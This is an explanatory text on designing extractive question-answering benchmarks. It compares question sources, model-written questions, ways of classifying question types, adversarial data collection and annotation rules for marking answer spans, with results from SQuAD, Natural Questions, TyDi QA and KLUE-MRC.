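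Lee and colleagues trained this network to match a sentence with the text surrounding it in Wikipedia. In 90% of cases they removed the sentence from that text first, so that the network had to learn which texts belong together even when they don't use the same words. The same type of program then picked an answer from the blocks either method found. The table gives the percentage of test questions with an exact match.

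| Dataset | Source of the questions | Word matching (BM25) | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google queries | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | Real queries, some from early search engines | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia writers who knew the answer | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers who had read the paragraph | 33.2 | 20.2 |

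Learned search scored 7 to 19 points higher on the three datasets whose askers did not know the answer, and lower on the two whose question writers did know it. A developer who compared the two methods on SQuAD would therefore have picked the one that served real users less well. However, SQuAD's large gap is partly due to how the dataset was built. Its questions come from only 536 articles, so a system that learns to search mostly learns to find those articles. On questions that Lee and colleagues held back from the training set, which come from the same articles, the gap was only 1.6 points. They advise against using SQuAD for systems that learn to search.

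They also point to hints that someone without the answer would not include. One TriviaQA question asks what the author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* called his home in Hollywood, and also names the author. A SQuAD question asks which auto club besides the Automobile Club of Southern California "chose to simplify the divide", which makes little sense without the paragraph.

Information-seeking questions are also biased, towards answers that are easy to find with a search tool, because the asker does not know the answer and annotators usually need such a tool to find it. Lee and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, but they accept that methods like SQuAD's are necessary for collecting questions on a large scale.

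Clark and colleagues also tested how well training on SQuAD prepares a system for information-seeking questions. A version of multilingual BERT trained on SQuAD's English questions had an average F1 of 56.4 on the simplified TyDi QA task, compared with 79.0 for the version trained on TyDi QA's own questions in all its languages.

Most of this gap probably comes from language. The average covers eight languages and leaves out English, the only language in SQuAD. On TyDi QA's English questions, the version trained on SQuAD scored 73.4 and the version trained on TyDi QA scored 76.8. That gap is 3.4 points, compared with 34 in Telugu. Clark and colleagues conclude even from the English scores that SQuAD's questions have very limited value for training a system on questions like TyDi QA's. That seems too strong for a gap of 3.4 points, although the gap would probably be wider with equal amounts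 of data. SQuAD has more than twenty times as many English training questions as TyDi QA, which has fewer than 4,000 in the simplified task because more than half of its 9,211 have no minimal answer.

### The case for letting writers see the answer

Seen-answer questions, whose writers have read the passage that answers them, take much less work to produce. A SQuAD worker needed about 52 seconds to write a question and mark its answer. Natural Questions got its questions from the logs with almost no effort, but its annotators spent 80 seconds on each and found a short answer or a "yes" or "no" for only 36%, which works out to about 220 seconds for each such question. Many TyDi QA questions also lack answers, and the share varies by language. Annotators found a minimal answer for 42% of its English questions but only 22% of its Korean ones, so a builder who wants 10,000 Korean questions with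 minimal answers has to collect about 45,000. In SQuAD, the workers who supplied additional answers marked only 2.6% of the questions as unanswerable.

The answers are also clearer, because the writer wrote each question to fit a particular span. Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 6.1% of a sample of 192 SQuAD questions to be ambiguous, including cases where they disagreed with the worker's answer. In NewsQA, workers agreed that the article had no answer for 9.5% of questions and reached no agreement on another 4.5%. When Trischler and colleagues had the same four people answer 1,000 questions from each benchmark, the four scored an F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA. Some of this difference comes from article length. Still, the less people agree on the answers, the harder it is to tell whether a system's low score comes from bad reading or debatable questions.

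The remaining advantage of seen-answer questions is control. Builders can commission questions on a particular skill and, because the writer has already supplied the correct answer, test each question against a language model as soon as the worker writes it, as Sugawara and colleagues did. With search queries, builders can only select from what people happened to ask. Seen-answer questions therefore suit a benchmark that tests particular reading skills, as long as the builders measure the overlap and do not present the score as a forecast of how well the system will serve people searching for information.

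### Questions written by language models

A language model that writes questions about an article also sees the answers as it writes, but it works far faster than crowdworkers. For languages with few available annotators, using one may be the only practical way to build a benchmark. Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) used this method for Faroese in *FoQA*. They gave GPT-4-turbo Wikipedia articles of more than 1,000 characters and asked for two to ten questions on each. Each answer had to be as short as possible and copied exactly from the article. A program discarded output in the wrong format.

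In a second step, the same model reworded each question to reduce word matching. Simonsen and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Jane Smith is an executive and her bike is red." The original question asks for the colour of Jane Smith's bike, and the reworded one asks for the colour of the executive's bicycle. In practice, the changes were probably simpler than this, because the model received only the question and not the article. It could replace "bike" with "bicycle" but lacked the information that Jane Smith was an executive. Simonsen and colleagues did not measure whether the rewording made the questions harder.

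A native speaker checked 4,130 of the 10,001 questions that the model had written and accepted 1,759 (43%) unchanged. Another 1,908 (46%) were faulty, 222 had wrong answers, and the remaining 241 were corrected. The accepted and corrected questions make up the final benchmark of 2,000. Most errors were grammatical, such as the wrong gender, a missing preposition before a year, or Icelandic words in place of Faroese ones. Simonsen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4-turbo did better on its own wording by comparing its results on the corrected questions before and after correction. It did significantly better on the human-corrected versions.

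Smart (2025), in *MultiWikiQA*, applied almost the same procedure to 306 languages with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and obtained 1,220,757 questions, about six times as many as TyDi QA. The human checks were much lighter. In 30 of the languages, 156 volunteers rated samples of the questions from one to three stars for fluency, and every language averaged more than two. But two stars meant that part of the question looked wrong, so an average slightly above two could still mean errors in many questions. Smart also told the raters to ignore whether a question was answerable. The best of the six systems Smart tested averaged an F1 of 55.8 across 261 languages. Without a check of the answers, there is no way to tell how much of the remaining 44 points is due to difficult questions and how much to faulty ones.

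Neither project compared its questions with human-written ones. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) made that comparison in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, for systems that search a collection of documents and then have a language model write the answer. They drew 100 questions at random from SQuAD and had GPT-4o write another 100 about 20 of SQuAD's articles. They repeated this with three other datasets, two of them based on questions that users had asked a software company's assistants.

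The systems consistently scored lower on the human-written questions than on the generated ones. Both kinds of question gave largely the same results for how much text a system should retrieve, but they often gave different rankings of the language models that write the answers, sometimes reversing the order. The evidence is limited because van Elburg and colleagues compared only four or five systems at a time. The two SQuAD sets also contain different kinds of question. The human-written ones have answers of about four words, while GPT-4o, which was not told to copy its answers from the text, tended to ask broader questions with answers a sentence long.

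For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-turbo write new versions of DROP, which tests arithmetic and counting, and CondaQA, which tests negation and whose answers are mostly "yes", "no" or "don't know". Neither is purely extractive, though both accept spans as answers. The original crowdworker instructions produced few usable questions, so Gill and colleagues rewrote the prompts over several rounds. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions per passage, and further calls to it filtered out the unsuitable ones. They judged that 88.7% of the resulting DROP questions and 72.8% of the CondaQA questions followed the original guidelines.

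Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in the field then compared human-written and model-written questions without knowing which was which. They judged the model's questions valid slightly more often, at 81.2% against 78.1% for DROP and 64.5% against 58.1% for CondaQA. But the model's questions were easier. The table shows how five language models scored on each version, measured by accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP.

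| Model tested | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every model gained between 17 and 24 points, and their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last place to first. GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions but gained only 3 points on CondaQA, so familiarity with its own style does not explain the change. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model's questions follow regular patterns and vary less than human ones. The human questions in CondaQA, for instance, are significantly longer.

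The DROP comparison slightly favours the human-written questions, because DROP's builders kept only questions that an older reading system could not answer, and Gill and colleagues applied no such filter. They conclude that new benchmarks meant to be difficult still need human annotators. All four studies used models from 2024 to write the questions. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in Faroese, but their questions may not be harder, since in this experiment the more valid questions were the easier ones.

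Model-written questions do not remove the cost of human work either. To make sure that the generated questions had clear answers, Gill and colleagues paid 59 people $1,744 for 1,242 answers, three per question. That is about $1.40 per answer, roughly ten times what SQuAD's builders paid for a question and answer together, although Gill's questions were harder and the workers had to pass a screening test.

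## Deciding which types of question to include

SQuAD's instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions but let them choose the type, and the builders classified the questions afterwards. KLUE-MRC's builders chose three types in advance and assigned each to a separate group of workers. Both approaches need a way to classify questions, and benchmark papers commonly do this by the kind of answer, the reasoning needed to find it, or the question word.

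### Sorting by the kind of answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues used a program to sort the answers in SQuAD's development set by type. The program separated dates and other numbers from the rest, used grammatical analysis to tell noun phrases from verb phrases and clauses, and divided proper names into people, places and others. The table gives each type's share of the answers, along with the F1 scores of human readers and the team's 2016 statistical model.

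| Type of answer | Example | Share | F1, 2016 model | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 October 1512 | 8.9% | 72.1 | 93.9 |
| Other number | 12 | 10.9% | 62.5 | 92.9 |
| Person | Thomas Coke | 12.9% | 56.2 | 95.4 |
| Place | Germany | 4.4% | 55.4 | 94.1 |
| Other name | ABC Sports | 15.3% | 52.2 | 92.6 |
| Common noun phrase | property damage | 31.8% | 46.5 | 88.3 |
| Adjective phrase | second-largest | 3.9% | 37.9 | 86.8 |
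| Verb phrase | returned to Earth | 5.5% | 31.2 | 82.4 |
| Clause | to avoid trivialization | 3.7% | 34.3 | 84.5 |
| Other | quietly | 2.7% | 34.8 | 86.1 |

Common noun phrases are the largest group of SQuAD answers, at 31.8%, while dates and other numbers together make up 19.8%. The model scored 72.1 on dates and 34.3 on clauses, but people scored only 9 points higher on dates than on clauses. Rajpurkar and colleagues explain that a passage usually contains only a few plausible dates or numbers, and most of these answers are a single word. A passage contains more names, but a program can still recognise them by their grammar. Clauses have no such clue, and the program also has to decide where they begin and end.

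The model's overall F1 of 51.0 is the average of these scores, weighted by each type's share of the questions. It averages 59.0 on questions whose answer is a date, number or name and 42.4 on the others. If the workers had asked only about dates, numbers and names, the same model would have scored 8 points higher. People average 93.7 on the first group and 87.1 on the second, so the model trails them by about 35 points on the first and 45 on the second, and the overall gap also depends on the mix of questions.

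The model was weak partly because it could return only phrases that its grammar software recognised as a unit, and 22.7% of the correct answers were not such phrases. Neural networks reached an F1 of about 70 within months, so the model's scores show how the mix of question types affects results but are a poor guide to how later systems perform.

### Sorting by the reasoning required

Rajpurkar and colleagues studied how a reader gets to an answer, which the kind of answer does not show. They took four questions from each of the 48 development articles and labelled all 192 by hand. A question could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

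| Label | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic variation: the answer sentence has a different structure from the question, even after a reader turns the question into a statement | The question asks which Shakespeare scholar is on the faculty; the text has a list of faculty that includes "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington" | 64.1% |
| Synonyms | The question has "called" where the text has "referred to" | 33.3% |
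| Several sentences: the reader has to combine them or work out what a pronoun refers to | The question asks what collection some museum galleries hold; one sentence names the galleries and a later one begins "They hold" | 13.6% |
| General knowledge | The question asks which "governing bodies" have a veto; the text names the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union | 9.1% |
| Ambiguous | The question asks for "the main goal" of punishment; the text mentions "a major goal" | 6.1% |

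All 192 questions differed from the answer sentence in wording or grammar, but other researchers found much more simple matching in SQuAD. The NewsQA team judged that word matching was enough for 39.8% of SQuAD's questions. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, labelled 100 SQuAD questions and found that for 57% the passage states the answer almost word for word.

These results probably differ because the researchers set different thresholds for their categories. In the table above, a single synonym is enough for a label, but a question with one changed word can still count as almost word for word. Rogers and colleagues note that nearly every paper on a new dataset includes such an analysis, and that the categories vary too much for direct comparison. The shares are more useful when the same people have labelled several datasets with one scheme. Bartolo and colleagues,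 for example, found almost word-for-word answers for 42% of a sample from Natural Questions, 15 percentage points fewer than in SQuAD.

### Measuring syntactic divergence

Hand labelling is too slow for a whole dataset, so Rajpurkar and colleagues also wrote a program that measures how much the grammar of a question differs from that of the sentence with the answer. They call this difference syntactic divergence. The program uses dependency trees, which connect each word of a sentence to the word it depends on and label the connection, for example as "subject". It works in five steps:

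1. Find the words that occur in both the question and the answer sentence. These are the anchors.
2. In the question's tree, follow the connections from an anchor to the question word.
3. In the sentence's tree, follow the connections from the same anchor to the answer.
4. Ignore the words along the two paths and count how many connections one would have to delete or insert to turn one path into the other.
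5. Do this for every anchor and keep the lowest count.

As a formula, with *a* standing for an anchor:

divergence = minimum over all *a* of edit distance (path from *a* to the question word, path from *a* to the answer)

One example is the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak," with "Wittenberg" as the anchor. "Wittenberg" modifies "went" in the question and "thronged" in the sentence, and the subjects of those verbs are "who" and "students". Both paths consist of a modifier connection followed by a subject connection, so the divergence is 0. If the article had instead contained the sentence "Luther's lectures drew students to Wittenberg," then "students" would be the object of "drew". The program would have to delete a subject connection and insert an object connection, for a divergence of 2. In a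 real example with a divergence of 6, the question is what impact the high school education movement had on the presence of skilled workers, and the text contains the statement that "there was an increase in skilled workers" during the movement.

The 2016 model's F1 fell as divergence rose, while people did about equally well at every level. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that the size of this fall could help show whether a system is learning to generalise in the right way. But their model relied partly on the dependency paths used to measure divergence, and removing them lowered its F1 from 51.0 to 46.4. A system that does not use grammar in this way might be less sensitive to divergence.

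The measure also does not count differences in vocabulary, so replacing "thronged" with "went" adds nothing to the count. A question with a divergence of 0 may still be hard, because other phrases in the passage may fit its grammar equally well.

### Sorting by question word

The easiest method is to count question words, which a program can do for a dataset of any size. Clark and colleagues compared TyDi QA's English development questions with SQuAD's this way.

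| Question word | SQuAD | TyDi QA (English) |
|---|---|---|
| What | 51% | 30% |
| How | 12% | 19% |
| Who | 11% | 9% |
| When | 8% | 14% |
| Where | 5% | 14% |
| Which | 5% | 3% |
| Why | 2% | 1% |
| Yes/no question | under 1% | 10% |

SQuAD has almost no yes/no questions because its answers have to be spans of the passage, while TyDi QA also accepts "yes" and "no" as answers. SQuAD probably has so many "what" questions because workers wrote them just after reading the passage. Someone who has just read about "property damage" can easily make that phrase the answer to a "what" question, and common noun phrases are SQuAD's largest answer type.

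Rogers and colleagues consider a question's first word a crude guide to its type. The answer to a "what" question can be a colour, a country or a day of the week, so labelling half of SQuAD as "what" questions reveals little about them. The first word also indicates the kind of answer, not how to find it. The Wittenberg question begins with "who", but so would a question that required combining three sentences to identify a person.

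The method is also hard to use outside English. Clark and colleagues made the comparison only for English, one of their 11 languages, because question words can work differently depending on context, which makes comparisons across languages hard to interpret.

### Requesting types in advance: KLUE-MRC

Builders can influence the mix of question types indirectly by choosing passages that suit a type, as DROP's builders did with number-heavy text. Park and colleagues asked for each type directly. They wanted KLUE-MRC to test several abilities and to be harder than KorQuAD, where systems had soon outperformed people. After a tutorial, 80 crowdworkers each wrote 15 trial questions. The builders kept 60 of the workers, each of whom then wrote one of three types of question.

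For a paraphrase question, the worker rewords a sentence from the passage and must change its structure or its vocabulary. Swapping neighbouring phrases does not count as changing the structure, and a change of vocabulary must include the verbs or modifiers. More than half of the question's words must be absent from the original sentence. In the guide's example, the passage describes the Couesnon River as the boundary between Brittany and Normandy. "What is the boundary of Brittany and Normandy?" is a bad question because it repeats the text, and "What distinguishes Brittany and Normandy?" is a good one. At least in this English translation, the good question is also vaguer, since two regions can differ in many ways.

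**Several sentences.** Park and colleagues knew from earlier research that many questions that seem to need several sentences can be answered from one. To avoid this, workers had to follow three steps:

1. Find at least two statements in the passage that have something in common, such as a person or a period.
2. Choose one of the things they have in common as the answer.
3. Write a question about it.

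One example uses a passage about the Roman Empire. One sentence dates the empire's greatest extent to the reign of Trajan, from 98 to 117, and the next gives its area as two-thirds of that of the United States today. The question asks when the empire was two-thirds the size of the United States. A reader needs both sentences to answer it, because the one about the area contains no date. However, the passage mentions only one other period, the 5th century, so a system that guessed between the two would be right half the time.

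An **unanswerable** question must mention something from the passage, and the passage must contain a plausible wrong answer but no correct one. For example, the passage gives the type of network connection used by servers that need little bandwidth, and the question asks about servers that need a lot.

For all three types, workers could not copy phrases from the passage or write questions that needed outside knowledge, so KLUE-MRC deliberately leaves out the "general knowledge" questions that make up 9.1% of the SQuAD sample. Every part of a question also had to matter for finding the answer. Workers therefore had to avoid expressions that occur only once in the passage, because a system could go straight to that place and ignore the rest of the question.

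Inspectors checked every question against the general and type-specific rules, and the writer of any question that failed revised it using the inspector's comments. Park and colleagues also reread the whole dataset at the end and removed 173 examples with offensive, biased or otherwise unethical content. They report no quotas for the three types. The table shows the resulting mix and how the types compare. Overlap is the average share of a question's words, ignoring grammatical particles and endings, that also occur in the passage. The last two columns give exact match for a Korean language model and for the best of three people on 1,000 test questions.

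| Type | Writers | Questions | Share | Overlap | Model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28 | 12,207 | 42% | 55–59% | 67.7 | 84.2 |
| Several sentences | 19 | 7,895 | 27% | 68% | 65.1 | 87.7 |
| Unanswerable | 13 | 9,211 | 31% | 55–59% | 72.5 | 86.5 |

On average, each writer produced about 710 unanswerable questions, 440 paraphrases or 420 questions on several sentences, depending on the type they worked on. There were no quotas, so the mix of types depended partly on how many people worked on each one and how fast they were. But Park and colleagues kept the mix the same in the training, development and test sets by dividing each type separately.

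The average overlap in KorQuAD is 70%, so the rules against copying clearly had an effect on the paraphrases and the unanswerable questions. The rules had almost no effect on the questions that need several sentences, perhaps because a question has to repeat enough details to connect two statements. The best person found these questions the easiest of the three types, but the model still trailed that person by 23 points on them, compared with 16 on paraphrases and 14 on unanswerable questions.

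The inspectors' judgement is the only check Park and colleagues report on whether such a question needs several sentences. A stricter test would give a system one sentence at a time and remove any question it answered correctly.

KLUE-MRC turned out harder than KorQuAD. A model trained on equal numbers of questions from both answered 85.0% of KorQuAD's development questions exactly, but only 69.8% of KLUE-MRC's test questions. The question types are probably not the only reason, since KLUE-MRC also includes news articles and sets a higher minimum length for passages.

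### Keeping only questions that a model fails

Writers can also try to write questions that a system answers incorrectly, a method called adversarial data collection. This gives the builders no direct control over question types, because the mix depends on the system's weaknesses and which of them the writers discover. DROP's builders used this method but also required particular types of answer. Bartolo and colleagues tested it under SQuAD's rules, with no restriction on the type of question.

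A crowdworker read a paragraph, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. A model then answered the same question. If the F1 between the two answers was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again. The threshold was low so that a worker could not succeed just because the model chose a slightly longer or shorter span. If the worker marked "New York" and the model returned "New York City", F1 was 80%, so the model's answer counted as correct.

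Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure three times, each time with a stronger model trained on SQuAD. They first used BiDAF, a neural network that predates large pretrained language models, and then the pretrained models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Each run produced 12,000 questions. Three other people then tried to answer each development and test question, and the researchers discarded a question if none of their answers matched the question writer's.

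| Model to beat | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Average time per task (up to five questions) | Questions that others could answer | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, including training and checking workers. That is nearly six times the estimated 13 cents workers were paid per question for SQuAD. Stronger models also led to questions that people found harder, so some of the difficulty came from unclear or faulty questions as well as demanding ones. If this trend continues, a current language model would leave writers with even fewer questions that other people can answer.

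Writing questions against a model changed the question types considerably. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF, compared with 57% in SQuAD. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. Questions more often involved rewording, outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Fewer answers were dates, names and numbers, and more were common noun phrases and verb phrases. SQuAD's 2016 model did better on the first group than on the second, so writers were steering away from the answers that are easiest for programs.

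The mix of question types also depended on the model the questions were written against. Comparisons, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11% of the sampled questions for BiDAF but only 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was worse at them.

### Are the harder questions better for training?

Bartolo and colleagues next trained models on 10,000 questions from each set and tested them on other datasets. For DROP and Natural Questions, they used only questions that fit SQuAD's format. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores.

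| Trained on | SQuAD | Questions written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Questions written against BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

When RoBERTa was trained on questions written against the weakest model, BiDAF, it scored less than 3 points lower on SQuAD and 16 points higher on DROP. It did nearly as well as when it was trained on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Questions written against stronger models were less useful for SQuAD and Natural Questions. RoBERTa no longer lost points on SQuAD when it was also trained on the full SQuAD training set. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that the method is promising, especially for older datasets on which models already outscore people,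 and that the questions it produces remain useful for training after stronger models appear.

SQuAD's workers and the "Beat the AI" workers took part years apart, under different pay and selection rules, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with the model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups wrote five questions on each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and the first two groups got another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000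 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

From these, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions for the BERT group's passages. The first contains only questions that fooled BERT. The second is a random selection of the same writers' questions, whether or not they fooled BERT. The third contains questions from the writers who had no model to beat. Each passage has the same number of questions in all three sets. The table gives the F1 of RoBERTa after training on each set, and the last row is the average over 12 existing datasets, including the five above it.

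| Test questions | Fooled BERT | Random selection from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa (from *Beat the AI*) | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| Natural Questions | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

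Training on questions that fooled BERT helped with other adversarial questions, including DROP's, but hurt performance on most of the rest. The effect was stronger for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead. Adding the adversarial questions to the 23,100 Natural Questions examples the models had trained on made the differences smaller but did not reverse the general pattern. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training data costs more but offers no clear benefit for handling new kinds of text.

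Training on randomly selected questions gave higher scores than training on questions that BERT got wrong, on all 12 datasets and by almost 5 points on average. Discarding the questions that the model gets right therefore makes the training data worse, probably because it removes ordinary questions that a system also needs to learn from.

Writers in the experiment also asked different types of question when the model was present. In the development set, 13% of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 9% of a random sample from the BERT group and 4% of the questions that fooled BERT. The share beginning with "what" rose from 37% to 44% and 52% across the same three sets. Since writers were assigned to groups at random, the model's presence must have caused the difference. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers noticed which questions BERT answered easily and stopped asking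 them. Some writers also used tricks to earn the bonus. One asked for the number in the passage that was "one digit less than the largest number", although the instructions ruled out questions about the text itself.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that training on adversarial questions helps models answer other adversarial questions, and that training on questions written against a strong model transfers less well to ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues emphasise how small this loss is when the questions are written against a weak model. They tested only on SQuAD, Natural Questions and DROP, and the largest gain was on DROP, whose builders also used BiDAF as the model to beat. The other study's randomised comparison is stronger evidence of the method's own effect, and its 12 datasets are a broader test.

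### Unfairness to the model that writers had to beat

A test set should, above all, rank systems correctly. If writers must produce questions that a particular model gets wrong, the resulting set puts that model at a disadvantage. BERT's exact match was 0 on the questions written against it. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, it answered 18.9% of the test questions exactly, so some of the questions were hard only for the original copy of the model.

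Questions written to fool one model can also put other copies of that model at a disadvantage, which can change a ranking. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored about 3 F1 points higher than BERT on the questions written against BiDAF and on those written against BERT, but 1.5 points lower on the questions written against RoBERTa.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm called AFLite with 18 models to remove easy examples from existing test sets. Filtering with stronger models produced harder test sets. Smaller experiments on two collections that people had written to make models fail, including the questions from "Beat the AI", showed the same pattern, and the performance of the model that the writers had to beat dropped disproportionately.

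Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models at once, so that a question's difficulty depends less on the quirks of any one model. Kaushik and colleagues prefer to give workers an ordinary question and ask them to edit it until the model fails, which should keep the mix of question types closer to what people ask without a model.

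## Writing the annotation guide and marking the answers

Two careful annotators can agree on the answer to a question and still highlight different words in the passage, which the scoring program then treats as an error. To prevent this, benchmark builders write an annotation guide that defines a usable question and an acceptable answer, sets rules for how much text to mark, and gives examples. The guide for Natural Questions did not have to cover question writing, because the questions came from Google searches.

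### A guide built as a series of decisions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues divided the work into three stages, and the same annotator completes all three for a question:

1. **Judge the question.** The annotator rejects bad queries, such as ambiguous ones, before seeing the page, and work on them ends here. A good question asks for a fact and could have a name or an explanation as its answer.
2. **Mark the long answer.** The annotator now sees the page and marks the earliest paragraph, table, list or list item from which a reader could work out the complete answer. If the page does not answer the question, or if the information is scattered over several paragraphs, the annotator marks "no answer".
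3. **Mark the short answer.** Within the long answer, the annotator marks the name or names that answer the question, chooses "yes" or "no", or records that no short answer is possible.

For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about Booth's appearance and the short answer is "jet-black", without the word "hair". For "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", the annotator marked a paragraph that lists telephony among the functions the setting disables, and chose "no". The table shows the training questions by type of answer.

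| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, no answer marked on the page | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and "yes" or "no" | 1% |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% |

Of all the questions, 86% passed the first stage and 49% received a long answer. Annotators therefore found a long answer for 57% of the questions they accepted, and could shorten 73% of those answers to a phrase, "yes" or "no".

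Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the questions without answers in the dataset, including the bad ones, so the label NULL has several meanings. More than a quarter of the questions with no long answer (14 of 51 percentage points) are labelled NULL because an annotator rejected the question before seeing the page, which may contain a reasonable answer. A system cannot predict these labels by looking only for evidence in the text, although it may learn to recognise badly worded queries.

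The second stage specifies the earliest passage because Wikipedia pages often repeat a fact, but this did not remove all disagreement. When 25 annotators worked on the query "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb", they marked seven different passages about tungsten in the article on incandescent light bulbs. They had the same rule but disagreed about whether an early mention was enough to answer the question. TyDi QA's annotators had more freedom because Clark and colleagues asked them to select the best paragraph instead of the earliest.

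### How much text to mark

Like SQuAD's workers, TyDi QA's annotators had to mark as little text as possible. Clark and colleagues define the minimal answer as the shortest satisfactory span, ideally one to three words, although a question like "What is an atom?" may need most of a sentence. They also asked annotators to leave out function words, such as "to" and "the", and not to mark a full sentence as a definition. Even so, the average answer in the English part of TyDi QA is 57 bytes long, or roughly ten words, so answers much longer than three words must be fairly common.

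An extreme case from Natural Questions shows why builders need such rules. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 annotators mark the answer to "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". The annotators split as follows:

- Fourteen chose some part of the phrase "to the lungs". Six of them marked the whole phrase, four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs".
- Six wanted more detail and marked longer phrases, such as one that names the valve and the arteries the blood passes through.
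- Five decided that the text contained no adequate short answer.

SQuAD's scoring program treats "the lungs" and "lungs" as identical. But if the reference answer is "to the lungs" and a system returns "lungs", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67, even though the answer is correct. The published summary of Natural Questions' guide contains no rule on function words. TyDi QA's rule would have led all fourteen annotators in the first group to mark "lungs".

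The other eleven annotators disagreed about what the asker wanted to know, which a rule about function words would not have resolved. A child doing homework may be satisfied with "lungs", while a medical student may need the arteries, and both could type the same query. If builders told annotators to always mark the least detailed correct answer, they would agree more often, but the reference answers would hide a real difference of opinion. Clark and colleagues cite research on the pitfalls of overly restrictive guides, and mention a yes/no question for which both "yes" and "no" were correct.

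Dates cause similar trouble. An Azerbaijani question in TyDi QA-WANA asks when the statesman Fazullah Rashiduddin died, and the article gives the date of his execution as 13 July 1318. Two annotators marked "1318" and one marked the full date. The year is shorter, but the full date is a better answer to "when", so the rule "as short as possible while still satisfactory" supports either choice. Riley and colleagues use the example to show how difficult it is to train people to mark answers identically.

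Their figures for Arabic suggest that whole groups of annotators may apply the same rule differently. The questions are in four regional varieties, but all the articles come from the same Arabic Wikipedia. The average minimal answer is 42 bytes for Iraqi questions, 60 for Egyptian, 84 for Jordanian and 145 for Algerian. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since a group that asks for more definitions will get longer answers, but that alone may not explain why the Algerian answers are more than three times as long as the Iraqi ones. Builders who work with several groups could check whether they apply the rule differently by giving them all the same small set of questions.

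English boundary rules can also fail in other languages. Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025), in *HeQ*, a Hebrew benchmark of 30,147 questions, give the example of a sentence that means "Yesterday I was at home". Hebrew attaches the words for "in" and "the" to the noun, so "in the house" is the single word *babayit*, while "house" is *bayit*. To mark only "house", an annotator would have to start the span inside a word, but most guides assume that answers begin and end at a space. Both *bayit* and *babayit* correctly answer "Where was I?", but a program that compares whole words finds no overlap and gives an F1 of 0. Cohen and colleagues therefore developed new guidelines and a new scoring method, and added several correct spans to each test question.

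### Answers in several pieces

Most extractive benchmarks allow only one span per answer, which excludes some ordinary questions. *MultiSpanQA* (Li, Vasardani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Which countries does the Danube River flow through?" The passage places the river's origin in Germany, then gives its direction and length before listing nine more countries, from Austria to Ukraine. A single span can cover the nine and leave out Germany, or it can run from "Germany" to "Ukraine" and include everything in between. Only ten of the 23 words in that longer span, not counting "the", are countries.

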